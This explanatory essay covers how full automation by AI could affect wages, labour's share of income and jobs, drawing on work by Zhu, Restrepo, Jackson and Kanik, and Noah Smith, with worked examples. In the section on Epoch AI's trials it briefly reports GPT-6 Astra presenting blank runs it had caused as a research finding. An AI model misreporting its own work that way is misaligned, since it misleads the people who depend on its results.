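# If AI does most work at almost no cost: wages, incentives and the sharing of machine output

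## The question, and the economics needed to follow it

The economics of full automation is the study of what would happen to wages, incomes and work if machines could do nearly every job. Economists have argued about machinery and pay since the early nineteenth century, but the machines they had in mind mostly took over particular tasks, such as weaving or bookkeeping, and left people plenty of others to move to. Artificial intelligence could take over a wider range of tasks, because the same system can draft a contract, write a program and perhaps, if attached to a robot, stack a shelf. It is not obvious which work would remain for people.

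The premise is that machines can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, and that an extra hour of machine work costs little. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task, whether or not it pays to use them for all of it. For example, a machine able to cut hair might earn more for its owner doing something else, in which case people would go on cutting hair. The premise also doesn't specify how many machines there are, how fast more can be built, or who owns them. Economists who accept it still reach opposite conclusions about wages, mostly because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

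### Three separate claims

Discussions of the premise often treat three separate claims as one: wages will fall, labour's share of income will fall, and people will have no jobs. Wages here means real wages, or what a day's pay will buy. The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work; the rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets.

The example of a village that makes only bread is enough to distinguish the claims. At the start, 100 people bake 1,000 loaves a day and earn 6 loaves each. The other 400 loaves go to the owners of the ovens and land.

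| Case | Want work | Have work | Loaves a day | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 6 | 60% |
| Only the labour share falls | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 12 | 30% |
| Only wages fall | 200 | 200 | 1,500 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Only jobs disappear | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 | 60% |
| Wages and labour share fall, jobs remain | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 2 | 5% |

Better ovens can quadruple output while pay only doubles, which halves the labour share but makes every baker richer. Wages alone fall if a hundred newcomers double the number of people sharing much the same ovens. Jobs alone disappear if new ovens need fewer but more skilled bakers, and law or custom stops the rest from offering to work for less. The labour share, wages and jobs are not fully independent, because if nobody works, the wage bill is zero and so is the labour share.

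The last row shows the outcome that most worries economists who take full automation seriously. Everyone willing to work for 2 loaves a day has a job, so the unemployment figures look fine, but a baker who lives on wages has lost two thirds of his income. Yet the village as a whole is four times as rich. If each villager owned a hundredth of the ovens and land, each would get 2 loaves a day in wages and 38 as an owner, compared with a total of 10 under the same ownership at the start.

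### What sets pay

In a competitive market, pay tends towards the marginal product of labour, the extra output gained from one more hour or day of work. Suppose another baker would add 8 loaves a day and the daily wage is worth 6 loaves. Any bakery gains 2 loaves a day by hiring, so bakeries compete for bakers and the wage rises. Each extra baker also adds a little less than the one before, because the number of ovens stays the same. The bidding stops when the last baker hired adds output worth exactly the wage. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes this textbook rule as W = P × ∂F/∂L, where W is the wage, P is the price of the product, and ∂F/∂L is the increase in output F from one more small unit of labour L.

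It follows that pay has little to do with how much a kind of work matters in total. A village cannot do without bakers, but if bakers are plentiful, one more adds little, so they all earn little. It also follows that a machine can raise or lower pay. A better oven can raise bakers' pay by making an extra baker more productive, while a machine that bakes unaided can lower it by giving the employer another way to get the same loaf.

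Pay can fall below the marginal product when employers have market power, which economists call monopsony. Suppose the only large employer in a town has ten workers at $20 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it must offer $21 and raise the other ten to $21 as well. Its hourly wage bill goes from $200 to $231, so the eleventh worker costs it $31 an hour. If she would add $28 of output an hour, the firm does not hire her, even though she would work for $21, and the wage stays at $20.

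Bargaining can move pay the other way, because a union, or a group of workers who are hard to replace, can win part of whatever a firm earns beyond what it needs to stay in business. Most models of full automation assume competition and leave out both complications. This is a simplification, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because an employer who can get the same work from a machine for $5 an hour overpays by $15 for every hour of human work at $20, however well the union negotiates.

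### Cheap tasks, scarce compute

"Costs little" can refer to marginal cost or average cost. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, leaving out what the producer has already spent. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units. If a company spends $1 billion to train an AI model and each task then uses $1 of electricity and chip time, the marginal cost of a task is $1 at any volume. The average cost is $11 over 100 million tasks and $2 over a billion. If the company charged only the marginal cost, it would never recover the $1 billion it spent on training.

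The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. It can be large even when no money changes hands. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an engineer had Anthropic's model Claude translate a large program, Bun, from one programming language to another. The work used about $165,000 of AI at list prices, but Sumner works for Anthropic, so the company did not pay that sum to an outside supplier. It gave up something close to $165,000 if paying customers would otherwise have used the same capacity, but little more than the electricity if the chips would have stood idle.

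The distinction applies to AI because a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, cost nothing to copy, while running a copy takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them. Chip time used for one customer's task is not available for another's. Zhu therefore describes an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out a task of many steps) as a technology for turning compute into work, whose supply can grow only as fast as the supply of compute. A common argument holds that because software costs nothing to copy, AI labour will be free and wages will go to zero. Zhu calls this reasoning wrong in its mechanism though partly right in its conclusion.

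A task can be very cheap while the machine that performs it stays valuable. Suppose a chip rents for $6 an hour and a task takes one minute. The task costs 10 cents, and the chip brings in over $50,000 a year if it is rented around the clock. If better software cuts the time per task to a tenth, each task costs about a cent. But if people then order twenty times as many tasks, they need twice as much chip time as before, and the chip's rent may well rise.

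Something like this has already happened on a small scale. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, found that customers of its assistant Copilot were running into usage limits as agents took on longer jobs. Willison, a programmer who blogs about such tools, pointed out that heavy users had used about a tenth as much six months earlier. GitHub responded with limits based on tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage.

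How long compute would stay scarce depends partly on how its supply responds to price. Zhu does not model this, but assumes that the response is weak in the short run and only moderate in the long run because of chip factories, electricity, water, land and politics. If machines could also build the factories and power stations, the long-run response might be much stronger, and the value of compute would fall towards the cost of making more of it.

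### Substitutes, complements and rent

Whether a growing stock of machines enriches workers or their competitors depends on how machines and people combine in production. Two inputs are gross complements if adding more of one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if adding more raises it.

A delivery business with ten vans and ten drivers earns $2,000 a day, split evenly between the van owners and the drivers. If ten more vans arrive but no more drivers, the business still earns $2,000. The van owners compete for drivers by accepting less, and nearly all the money goes to the drivers. Vans and drivers are gross complements, because adding vans reduces the vans' share of income. Now suppose the vans drive themselves and earn $100 a day each, alongside ten cyclists who also earn $100 each. Ten vans and ten cyclists bring in $2,000, split evenly. With thirty vans, the total rises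 to $4,000 and the vans' share rises from 50% to 75%, which makes vans and cyclists gross substitutes. Each cyclist still earns $100, as long as there are enough parcels to keep the price of a delivery from falling.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and σ is 2, firms use about 2% more machines per hour of labour, so spending on machines rises by about 1% relative to spending on wages. If σ is 1, relative spending stays the same. If σ is 0.5, firms use only 0.5% more machines per hour of labour, and relative spending on machines falls. Zhu argues that researchers should estimate σ for each task instead of sorting tasks into "automated" and "not automated". That seems right, given how differently the vans behave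 in the two halves of the example.

Owners' income also has two parts. The normal return is what an investor must receive to invest at all, and rent, in the economist's sense, is anything earned above that. If investors can get 5% elsewhere, a $100 million data centre has to earn $5 million a year after wear and running costs, or nobody will build it. If it earns $12 million, $7 million of that is rent. The rent might come from a patent, a lack of rivals, or a site with a power connection that nobody else can get. Rivals who are free to enter the market tend to compete rents away, but land and other things that nobody can reproduce may earn them indefinitely. If a government takes part of the $7 million, the data centre is still worth building, but if it also takes part of the $5 million, the data centre may not be.

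### What AI work could do, and what it cost, in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words. Customers could pay double to get answers 2.5 times faster.

Working out the cost of a job from the price per token requires knowing how many tokens the job takes, and a few projects and tests provide that information. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3. Even at $50 an hour, an eight-hour day of an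 expert's time would cost $400. These were "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases, and Chandra and colleagues think research still needs human experts to build the theories and choose the questions.

In a larger job, AI agents translated Bun, a program of 535,496 lines of code, in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If each cost an employer $250,000, the total would be $750,000. The AI cost $165,000, not counting Sumner's time or the repair of 19 known faults that the translation introduced.

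GitHub's similar rewrite of the software that runs Copilot's agent produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about fourteen and a half weeks. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, estimates that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of the lead engineer's time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, finds this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs.

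Rewrites suit agents unusually well, as Engineer's Codex points out, because the old program serves as a specification for the new one. They are also poor evidence about lost jobs. Sumner says the team would never have attempted the translation without the agents, and Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says much the same of GitHub's rewrite, which was too large to afford before. The cheap machine work therefore added output instead of costing engineers a year's pay.

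A success can also cost far more than an attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and the model settled 3% of them. That is up to $10,000 for each conjecture settled, which may still be a bargain.

The models did ordinary office work well, but not yet well enough to meet the standard expected of employees. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and marked the results as it would an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, which they count as failure because a person must still find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not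 return an answer, then presented those blanks as a finding about the models under test. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it in one try. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in November and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the employee standard.

AI agents score lower on freelance work, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Cost also limits automation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent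 Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth paying Fable 5.2 to do. All of these tests cover only work that a person can do at a computer, whereas full automation would also have to include jobs such as nursing, plumbing and cooking.

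## How the cost of machines could cap wages

Once a machine can do a job as well as a person, employers have no reason to pay the person more than the machine would cost. The replication cost, which is the cost of the compute and equipment needed to do the worker's job, therefore caps the worker's wage. The worker's training, experience and living costs don't affect this cap. Suppose compute rents for $2 a unit and an hour of some job takes 5 units. The cap is then $10 an hour. If better software halves the compute needed, the cap falls to $5, and if the rent on compute then doubles, the cap returns to $10.

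The ceiling doesn't always determine the wage. If enough people will do the job for $8, employers hire them instead of using machines. If the wage is $15, employers switch to machines until people either accept $10 or find other work. The wage has to equal $10 only when people and machines do the same job side by side. Zhu derives these three cases and writes the ceiling as λ × k × r, where r is the rent on a unit of compute, k is the number of units a machine uses in an hour of work, and λ is the number of machine hours needed to replace one human hour. In the example, r is $2, k is 5 and λ is 1. If a person did twice as much in an hour as the machine, λ would be 2 and the ceiling would be $20.

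Where people and machines do the same work, a shortage of workers no longer raises pay. If half of all translators retired, their clients would rent more compute instead of offering the remaining translators more money. Zhu therefore argues that the compute market, not the labour market, sets the wage. This holds only if there is enough compute. If replacing the retired translators took a large part of the world's chips, the rent on chips would rise, and translators' pay would rise with it.

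The ceiling also rests on the strong assumption that the machine is a perfect substitute for the worker. Suppose someone who earns $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking each hour's worth of machine work. That adds $10 to the replication cost, so the ceiling in the first example rises from $10 to $20. Zhu points out that employers pay for things other than output, such as having someone to hold responsible when a contract goes wrong, and this can keep pay above the ceiling.

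Most jobs mix work that machines can do with work that they can't. Zhu imagines a junior paralegal who spends 80% of the week on tasks such as extracting clauses from contracts, and a senior lawyer who spends 30% on similar tasks and the rest on strategy, clients and court. If machines cap pay for the work they can do at $5 an hour and other work pays $50, the paralegal's average hour is worth $14 and the lawyer's $36.50. Zhu thinks the lawyer's pay may even rise, because cheap document review makes a good strategist more productive.

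### Where the ceiling is now

Zhu estimates the ceiling from the rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip common in data centres. At 2024–25 prices of $2 to $5 an hour, and assuming one chip-hour for each hour of skilled office work, the ceiling is $1 to $10 an hour, depending on how productive the person is compared with the machine. For simple tasks that a small model can do, it is 5 to 20 cents. Zhu presents these ceilings as illustrations. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent was $3.53 an hour, still within the 2024–25 range, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

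Finished projects are a better guide, because their cost includes the AI company's profit margin and all the false starts. The AI used to translate Bun cost $27.50 for each hour engineers would have needed, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, while an engineer costs $125 an hour. On the physics calculations, GPT-6 Astra cost less than 40 cents for each hour an expert would have needed.

The first machine able to do a job may cost more than a person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace, using a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task agents can complete. At their cheapest, the 2025 models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a software engineer. But OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. Ord warns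 that the figures for OpenAI's models rest on estimated prices and may be several times too high. Even so, the replication cost clearly varies widely from task to task, so there is no single wage ceiling for office work.

The ceiling also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its compute grew 2.6 times. Each unit of agent work therefore took over 40% less compute than a year earlier, which would lower the ceiling by the same percentage if the rent on compute stayed constant. Sevilla (2026) reports in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so the rent may rise. Zhu calculates that if software kept improving steadily and the rent stayed constant, the ceiling would fall towards zero over the long run.

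However, a lower ceiling on wages in dollars does not necessarily make anyone poorer. When machines cost less to run, the goods they make also sell for less, so how much a day's pay can buy depends on the whole economy.

### When machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy under full automation. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. His two main assumptions are that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and that total compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI to mean that some finite amount of compute is enough for each kind of valuable work. This includes physical work, so "compute" also covers the energy that machines use.

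Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, even in work that seems to need a human touch. In the model, such work just takes a lot of compute. An AI therapist that never gets tired, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour might be very expensive to run, but he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead.

People, machines or both can do each kind of work. Restrepo writes this as X = L + Q/α, where X is the amount of work done, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute machines use, and α is the compute needed to replace one human hour. If α is 5, 100 units of compute add as much as 20 hours of human work.

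He then divides work into two kinds. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, output cannot keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is also valued, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Crafts, hospitality, design and customer support might be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics might be too.

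This resembles the distinction between gross complements and gross substitutes but doesn't quite match it, although Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* suggests that it does in standard models. An input with an elasticity of substitution of 2 with everything else is a gross substitute. If its quantity stays fixed while output grows a hundredfold, its share of income falls to a tenth of what it was, but its price rises tenfold and keeps rising as output grows, so it is still a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition.

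Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose only people repair power lines. They can do only so many repairs, while growing compute expands everything else, so the price of a repair rises without limit. A machine needs a fixed amount of compute to do the same repair. Eventually the price of a repair exceeds the cost of that compute, and somebody starts using machines. People may continue to repair power lines alongside them. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not prevent this.

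In a hypothetical village of 100 people, each meal takes an hour of farming and an hour of cooking, and anyone can do either. Without machines, 50 people farm and 50 cook, so the village makes 50 meals an hour and each person earns half a meal. Then machines arrive that use 4 units of compute for an hour of farming and 6 for an hour of cooking, so machines alone can make a meal with 10 units. A person saves 4 units by farming for an hour and 6 by cooking, so everyone cooks and earns what 6 units can produce, which is 0.6 meals an hour. With 10,000 units of compute an hour, the village makes (10,000 + 100 × 6) ÷ 10 = 1,060 meals an hour.

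| What machines can do | Compute | Meals an hour | Hourly wage, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Farm only | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Farm and cook | 10,000 | 1,060 | 0.6 | 5.7% |
| Farm and cook | 100,000 | 10,060 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Farm and cook | 1,000,000 | 100,060 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

Restrepo's general formula has the same form. When all work is bottleneck work, output is Y = A × (Q + H), where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is all human labour measured by the compute it saves, and A is the output gained from one more unit of compute (a tenth of a meal in the village). Before machines could do everything, an extra cook was useless without an extra farmer. Afterwards, the contributions of people and compute to output add together, and a worker is worth a fixed amount of compute. Total wages in the village stay at 60 meals an hour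 while output keeps growing, so labour's share of output tends to zero.

The wage is higher than in the village without machines, so it does not tend to zero. Restrepo proves that total wages cannot fall below that starting point if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. Some people can still lose, even if the total does not fall. If half the villagers could only farm and the other half could only cook, cooks would earn 0.6 meals, but farmers would earn 0.4, down from the half meal each villager got from an even split before.

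The village also shows that the wage ceiling can fall in dollars without reducing what workers can buy. If better software halves the compute needed for both jobs, a cook saves 3 units instead of 6, but a meal now takes only 5 units, so the wage is still 0.6 meals. Cooks lose if cooking becomes easier to automate but the other things they buy don't. If cooking took 1 unit and farming still took its original 4, a cook who couldn't farm would earn only 0.2 meals.

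People may keep doing supplementary work permanently, but the compute needed to replace them still limits their pay. Suppose singing is the only work a few villagers can do, and a machine would need 20 units of compute to sing as well for an hour. The same compute could make two meals, so nobody automates the singing as long as singers charge less than that. A singer's pay can never exceed two meals an hour, however rich the village gets. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might survive this way, because automating it would never be worth the compute. The jobs would be steady, but their pay wouldn't rise.

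Wages stay flat in this version partly because nothing improves except the amount of compute. Restrepo also considers an economy in which machines do scientific research, so that better technology makes both people and compute more productive. His formulas imply that wages then rise with technology. For example, suppose compute grows by 10% a year and technology grows half as fast, because new ideas get harder to find. Wages then grow by 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years. Output grows by 15% a year, so the labour share still tends to zero.

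### How far away the limit is

Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the capacity that computers might eventually reach at 10⁵⁴. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, which is too low by a factor of billions.

By Restrepo's numbers, all the computers in the world have the computing capacity of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. Eight billion brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second. If machines could already do everything and people earned the value of computing power equal to that of their brains, labour's share of income would still be above 99.99%. If computers performed 10⁵⁴ operations a second, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

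The figure of 10²¹ is based on a 2023 estimate. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was already around 1.5 × 10²². If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match eight billion brains in about 9 to 14 years.

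However, the brain's computing capacity is a poor guide to the cost of replicating a person's work. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of that capacity but does arithmetic faster than any accountant. If one H100 could replace one skilled office worker, as Zhu assumes, 15 million H100s running around the clock could do the work of about 63 million people on a 40-hour week. On Restrepo's figures, the same chips match at most 1.5 million brains. Even 63 million is small compared with a world workforce of more than three billion.

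A result about the limit is also a poor guide to any particular decade. Benzell thinks there is a better than 90% chance that the labour share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60% to perhaps 5%, 10% or 20%, but a less than 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. Fradkin also doubts that the limit is very useful for predicting the next hundred years. These are personal judgements, but the table shows why the timing matters, since the wage is the same whether the labour share is 5.7% or 0.06%.

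### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages move toward the limit depends on whether compute or software is holding machines back. Suppose machines can do both jobs in the village from the start, but the village has no compute and builds it up slowly. The first units go into farming, where replacing an hour of work takes 4 units, compared with 6 in the kitchens. People move from the farms to the kitchens a few at a time. Once everybody is cooking, machines begin to cook as well, and the wage settles at 0.6 meals, having risen from 0.5 without ever dropping.

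In Restrepo's general version, the pay of workers who share a task with machines falls gradually as compute becomes more plentiful. It can recover after they move to work that machines don't yet do. But no one's wage drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

Now suppose the village has plenty of compute but no software that can cook. Machines do all the farming, all 100 people cook, and the village makes 100 meals an hour. Only cooks are in short supply, so they receive the whole output, which is 1 meal an hour each. Then somebody writes software that can cook. The wage immediately falls from 1 meal an hour to 0.6, while output rises more than tenfold.

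If software holds back the transition, the last workers to be replaced earn high wages until machines can do their jobs. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in such a period, because some workers earn a large premium for their scarcity while others have just lost theirs. Current salaries would also be a poor guide to choosing a career.

GitHub's usage limits and the rapid growth in demand for tokens in late 2026 suggest that a shortage of compute is holding back some work on computers. But machines still cannot do nursing or plumbing at all, and more chips alone would not change that.

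### What Restrepo's result depends on

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, question several of his assumptions, including that compute can replace all human work. They doubt that it could replace athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and win. They also show that this exception matters less than it seems to, because output can grow without limit if machines do enough kinds of work and the price of the remaining work stays within bounds. The labour share could tend to zero even if footballers kept their jobs.

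A more serious problem is that Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both compute and labour doubles output. Thompson and colleagues point out that growth might also need things that neither people nor machines can readily make, such as rare earth minerals. Then each extra unit of compute would add less output than the one before. Because a worker's pay is the value of the compute their work saves, wages would fall along with the value of compute. Restrepo accepts that other scarce inputs weaken his result, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

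Thompson and colleagues are also less sure than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI at all, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the village, the final wage of 0.6 meals is more than the 0.5 that people earned without machines, but less than the full meal they earned when machines could only farm. Whether full automation would raise or lower pay from today's level depends on how much of that pay people earn because only they can do certain work. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided, in which case workers might not receive even the value of the compute they save.

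Finally, compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary computer processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. By contrast, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Still, if chips and software stopped getting more efficient, more compute would require proportionally more money, and spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

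Slow progress in compute would keep the replication cost high and delay the point at which it limits wages. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate by Svanberg and others (2024) that for many tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That study covers one older kind of AI, and costs for work done on computers have been much lower in some cases, as in the physics calculations.

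### If people still build the machines

The outcome is different if AI takes human labour to make. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers into three groups. Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do work that AI can do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and also work in other industries. The third group, which includes doctors, teachers and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

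The price of AI directly caps the pay of workers it can replace. Their wage equals that price and falls as AI becomes more productive. Doctors and teachers earn a constant share of output, so their pay rises in line with the economy. Engineers do even better because AI companies and other employers compete for them.

The differences can be large even when the economy as a whole grows slowly. Jackson and Kanik illustrate the model with three equally large groups that start out on the same wage. In the version where engineers and substitutable workers contribute equally to building AI, their formulas give the following changes by the time AI has taken over all the work it can do outside the AI industry:

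| | Change since before AI |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
| Wage of substitutable workers | −45% |
| Wage of doctors, teachers and managers | +10% |
| Wage of engineers who build AI | +65% |

From then on, all three wages rise together. AI has to become another six times as productive before substitutable workers earn what they did at the start. If only engineers can build AI, displaced workers can't find jobs in the AI industry and their wages never stop falling.

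In the competitive version of this model, all income goes to labour, so the labour share stays at 100% even though some wages fall sharply. In Restrepo's limit, wages hold steady while the labour share falls towards zero. The models differ because Jackson and Kanik assume that people are needed to make AI and that AI can't replace doctors or teachers. Under full automation neither assumption holds, and everyone would be in the same position as the translators.

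In this model, translators who retrain as engineers earn more, but the pay gap between engineers and the remaining translators stays the same while the takeover is under way. Having more engineers lowers engineers' pay, which makes AI cheaper to build, and that lowers translators' pay by the same proportion.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a market where one company controls AI. The company charges more and sells less, so AI replaces fewer people and the workers it can replace lose less, but total output is lower. Real markets may fall between this monopoly and full competition. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If they held back capacity to keep rents high, they would also keep the ceiling on wages higher, and their customers would pay more.

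## Whether comparative advantage protects wages

Even if a machine is better than a person at every job, its owner may leave some of the work to people, because an hour the machine spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on another. A producer has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less other output to do that job than another producer would. David Ricardo set out the idea in 1817 to show that a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour makes everything more efficiently.

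Suppose a server with a robot attached can produce either 10 reports or 10 care visits to elderly people in an hour, while a person can produce either 1 report or 4 visits. The server is better at both jobs, but it gives up one report for each visit, while a person gives up only a quarter of a report, so people have the comparative advantage in visits. A person who writes for an hour adds 1 report. If she makes 4 visits instead, she frees 24 minutes of server time, enough to produce 4 reports.

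Her share of that gain depends on the number of servers. In the table, 100 people share the work with a growing number of servers, and customers want one visit with every report.

| Servers | Report-and-visit pairs an hour | Hourly wage, in reports | Hourly wage, in pairs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 20 | 240 | 1 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 100 | 700 | 4 | 2 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5,200 | 4 | 2 | 3.8% |
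| 10,000 | 50,200 | 4 | 2 | 0.4% |

Twenty servers can't write all the reports, so some people must write too, and they earn the price of 1 report an hour. Visitors can't earn more than that, because writers would switch to visiting. Once there are more than 40 servers, they write all the reports and have time left for visits. A server takes as long to make a visit as to write a report, so both sell for the same price, and a person who makes 4 visits an hour earns the price of 4 reports. Customers would send servers instead if people charged more, and server owners would compete to hire people who accepted less. Adding servers doesn't change what each one can do in an hour, so the wage stays at 4 reports.

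This is the replication cost again, since 4 visits take 0.4 of a server-hour. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar rule from a model of firms. In one case, some firms employ only people and others use only AI. If both kinds survive, the wage divided by the rent on AI equals people's productivity divided by AI's. A person who makes 4 visits in the time a server makes 10 therefore earns 40% of the server's rent.

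### Smith's argument

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist and blogger Noah Smith provoked a long debate by applying comparative advantage to AI. He accepted that AI may become better than people at everything, but thought most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He compared AI to an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the investor's time is worth more when spent on deals. AI is limited by compute in the way the investor is limited by time, and people don't need compute for their own work.

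When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he kept his original example of a doctor. In it, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, and a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it on the patient would be a waste, so the human doctor gets the work. Smith also expects such work to pay well, because a society that AI has made very rich would have plenty to spend. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

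Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to protect wages. Smith replied that the opportunity cost of AI would rise without limit, because a richer society would want more from AI.

More compute doesn't necessarily make each server-hour more valuable. In the table, a server-hour is worth 10 reports whether there are 100 servers or 10,000. A richer society wants more reports, but it also has more servers to write them. The same problem applies to Smith's doctor. Engineering is worth $2,000 only while it is in short supply. As compute grows, an extra hour of engineering becomes worth less, until seeing patients pays just as well. AI then does both jobs, and the human doctor has to match its price.

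Restrepo makes this point in terms of trade. He argues that Ricardo's example implies only that at least one of two countries specialises, so it is a mistake to think that comparative advantage makes both do so. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In the worked case, the servers correspond to the large country, and visits are bottleneck work, which machines in his model always end up sharing with people.

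At 4 reports an hour, people receive the whole gain from trade, as a small country can when it trades with a large one, and server owners would be no worse off without them. This is the most that people can get from comparative advantage alone. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute falls while compute is accumulating and then levels off. For it to keep rising, as Smith expects, something else has to change, such as technology.

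### A limit that people don't share

Smith complained in 2026 that many readers thought he had promised good jobs whatever happened. He had said only that they were possible, and in the repost he states the main condition, which is that AI must face some limit that people don't share. The limit could be, for example, a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He thinks the real danger is that AI takes so much land and energy that too little remains for people, much as motor vehicles displaced horses partly by making better use of scarce city land.

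The original essay had already distinguished compute from energy. Only AI needs compute, but people also need energy for heating, transport and growing food. If AI's owners could easily turn more energy into more compute, they might outbid people for it. Smith mentions the Colorado River, where agricultural businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

Noah Smith doubts that turning energy into compute will be easy. According to Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little while factory costs have risen, so something other than energy must make chips expensive to produce. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange of emails from March 2024, Newman objected that a more expensive factory is still worth building if its output is valuable enough. He asked why an owner who cared only about output would feed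 people instead of using the same resources to build more chip factories. Smith answered that this depends on the technology. The two agreed that a large part of the population could become destitute if no skills remained that only people have, AI faced no natural or legal limit, and none of the wealth was shared.

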